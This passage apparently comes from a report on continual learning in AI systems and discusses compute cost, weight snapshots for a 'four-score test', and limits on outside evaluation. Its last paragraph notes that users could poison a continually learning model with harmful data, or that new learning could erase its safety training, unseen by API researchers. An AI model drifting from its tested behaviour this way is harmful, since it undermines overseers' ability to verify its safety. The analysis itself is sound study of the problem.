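All of these comparisons assume that a model's weights stay fixed after release. A system that updated its weights as it worked would turn some of its inference into training, so dividing spending into training and use would be much less meaningful, though the definition of a training-time mechanism would not change.

How the cost grows would depend on whether customers share what the system learns. If a company combined what its system learned from all its customers into one set of weights, it could spread the cost over everyone, as it does with ordinary training. If each customer had a copy that learned only from that customer's work, the cost would grow with use, as inference costs do. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so a system that trained on everything it read would cost several times as much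 to run. Training on a small selection would cost much less.

Continual learning would also make the four-score test harder, because the "new weights" would change during the test. Researchers would need to save the weights before and after a period of use, then run both versions with the same procedure and an empty memory. Any remaining difference would come from changes to the weights. Researchers could do this with an open-weight model, but only the provider could save the weights of a hosted model.

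Goemans and colleagues point out that such a system could become less safe after testing, because a malicious user fed it harmful data or because new learning erased part of its safety training. An outside researcher using an API might notice the change in behaviour but, without the saved weights, could not tell whether it came from new learning, a change to the harness, or an ordinary update by the company.
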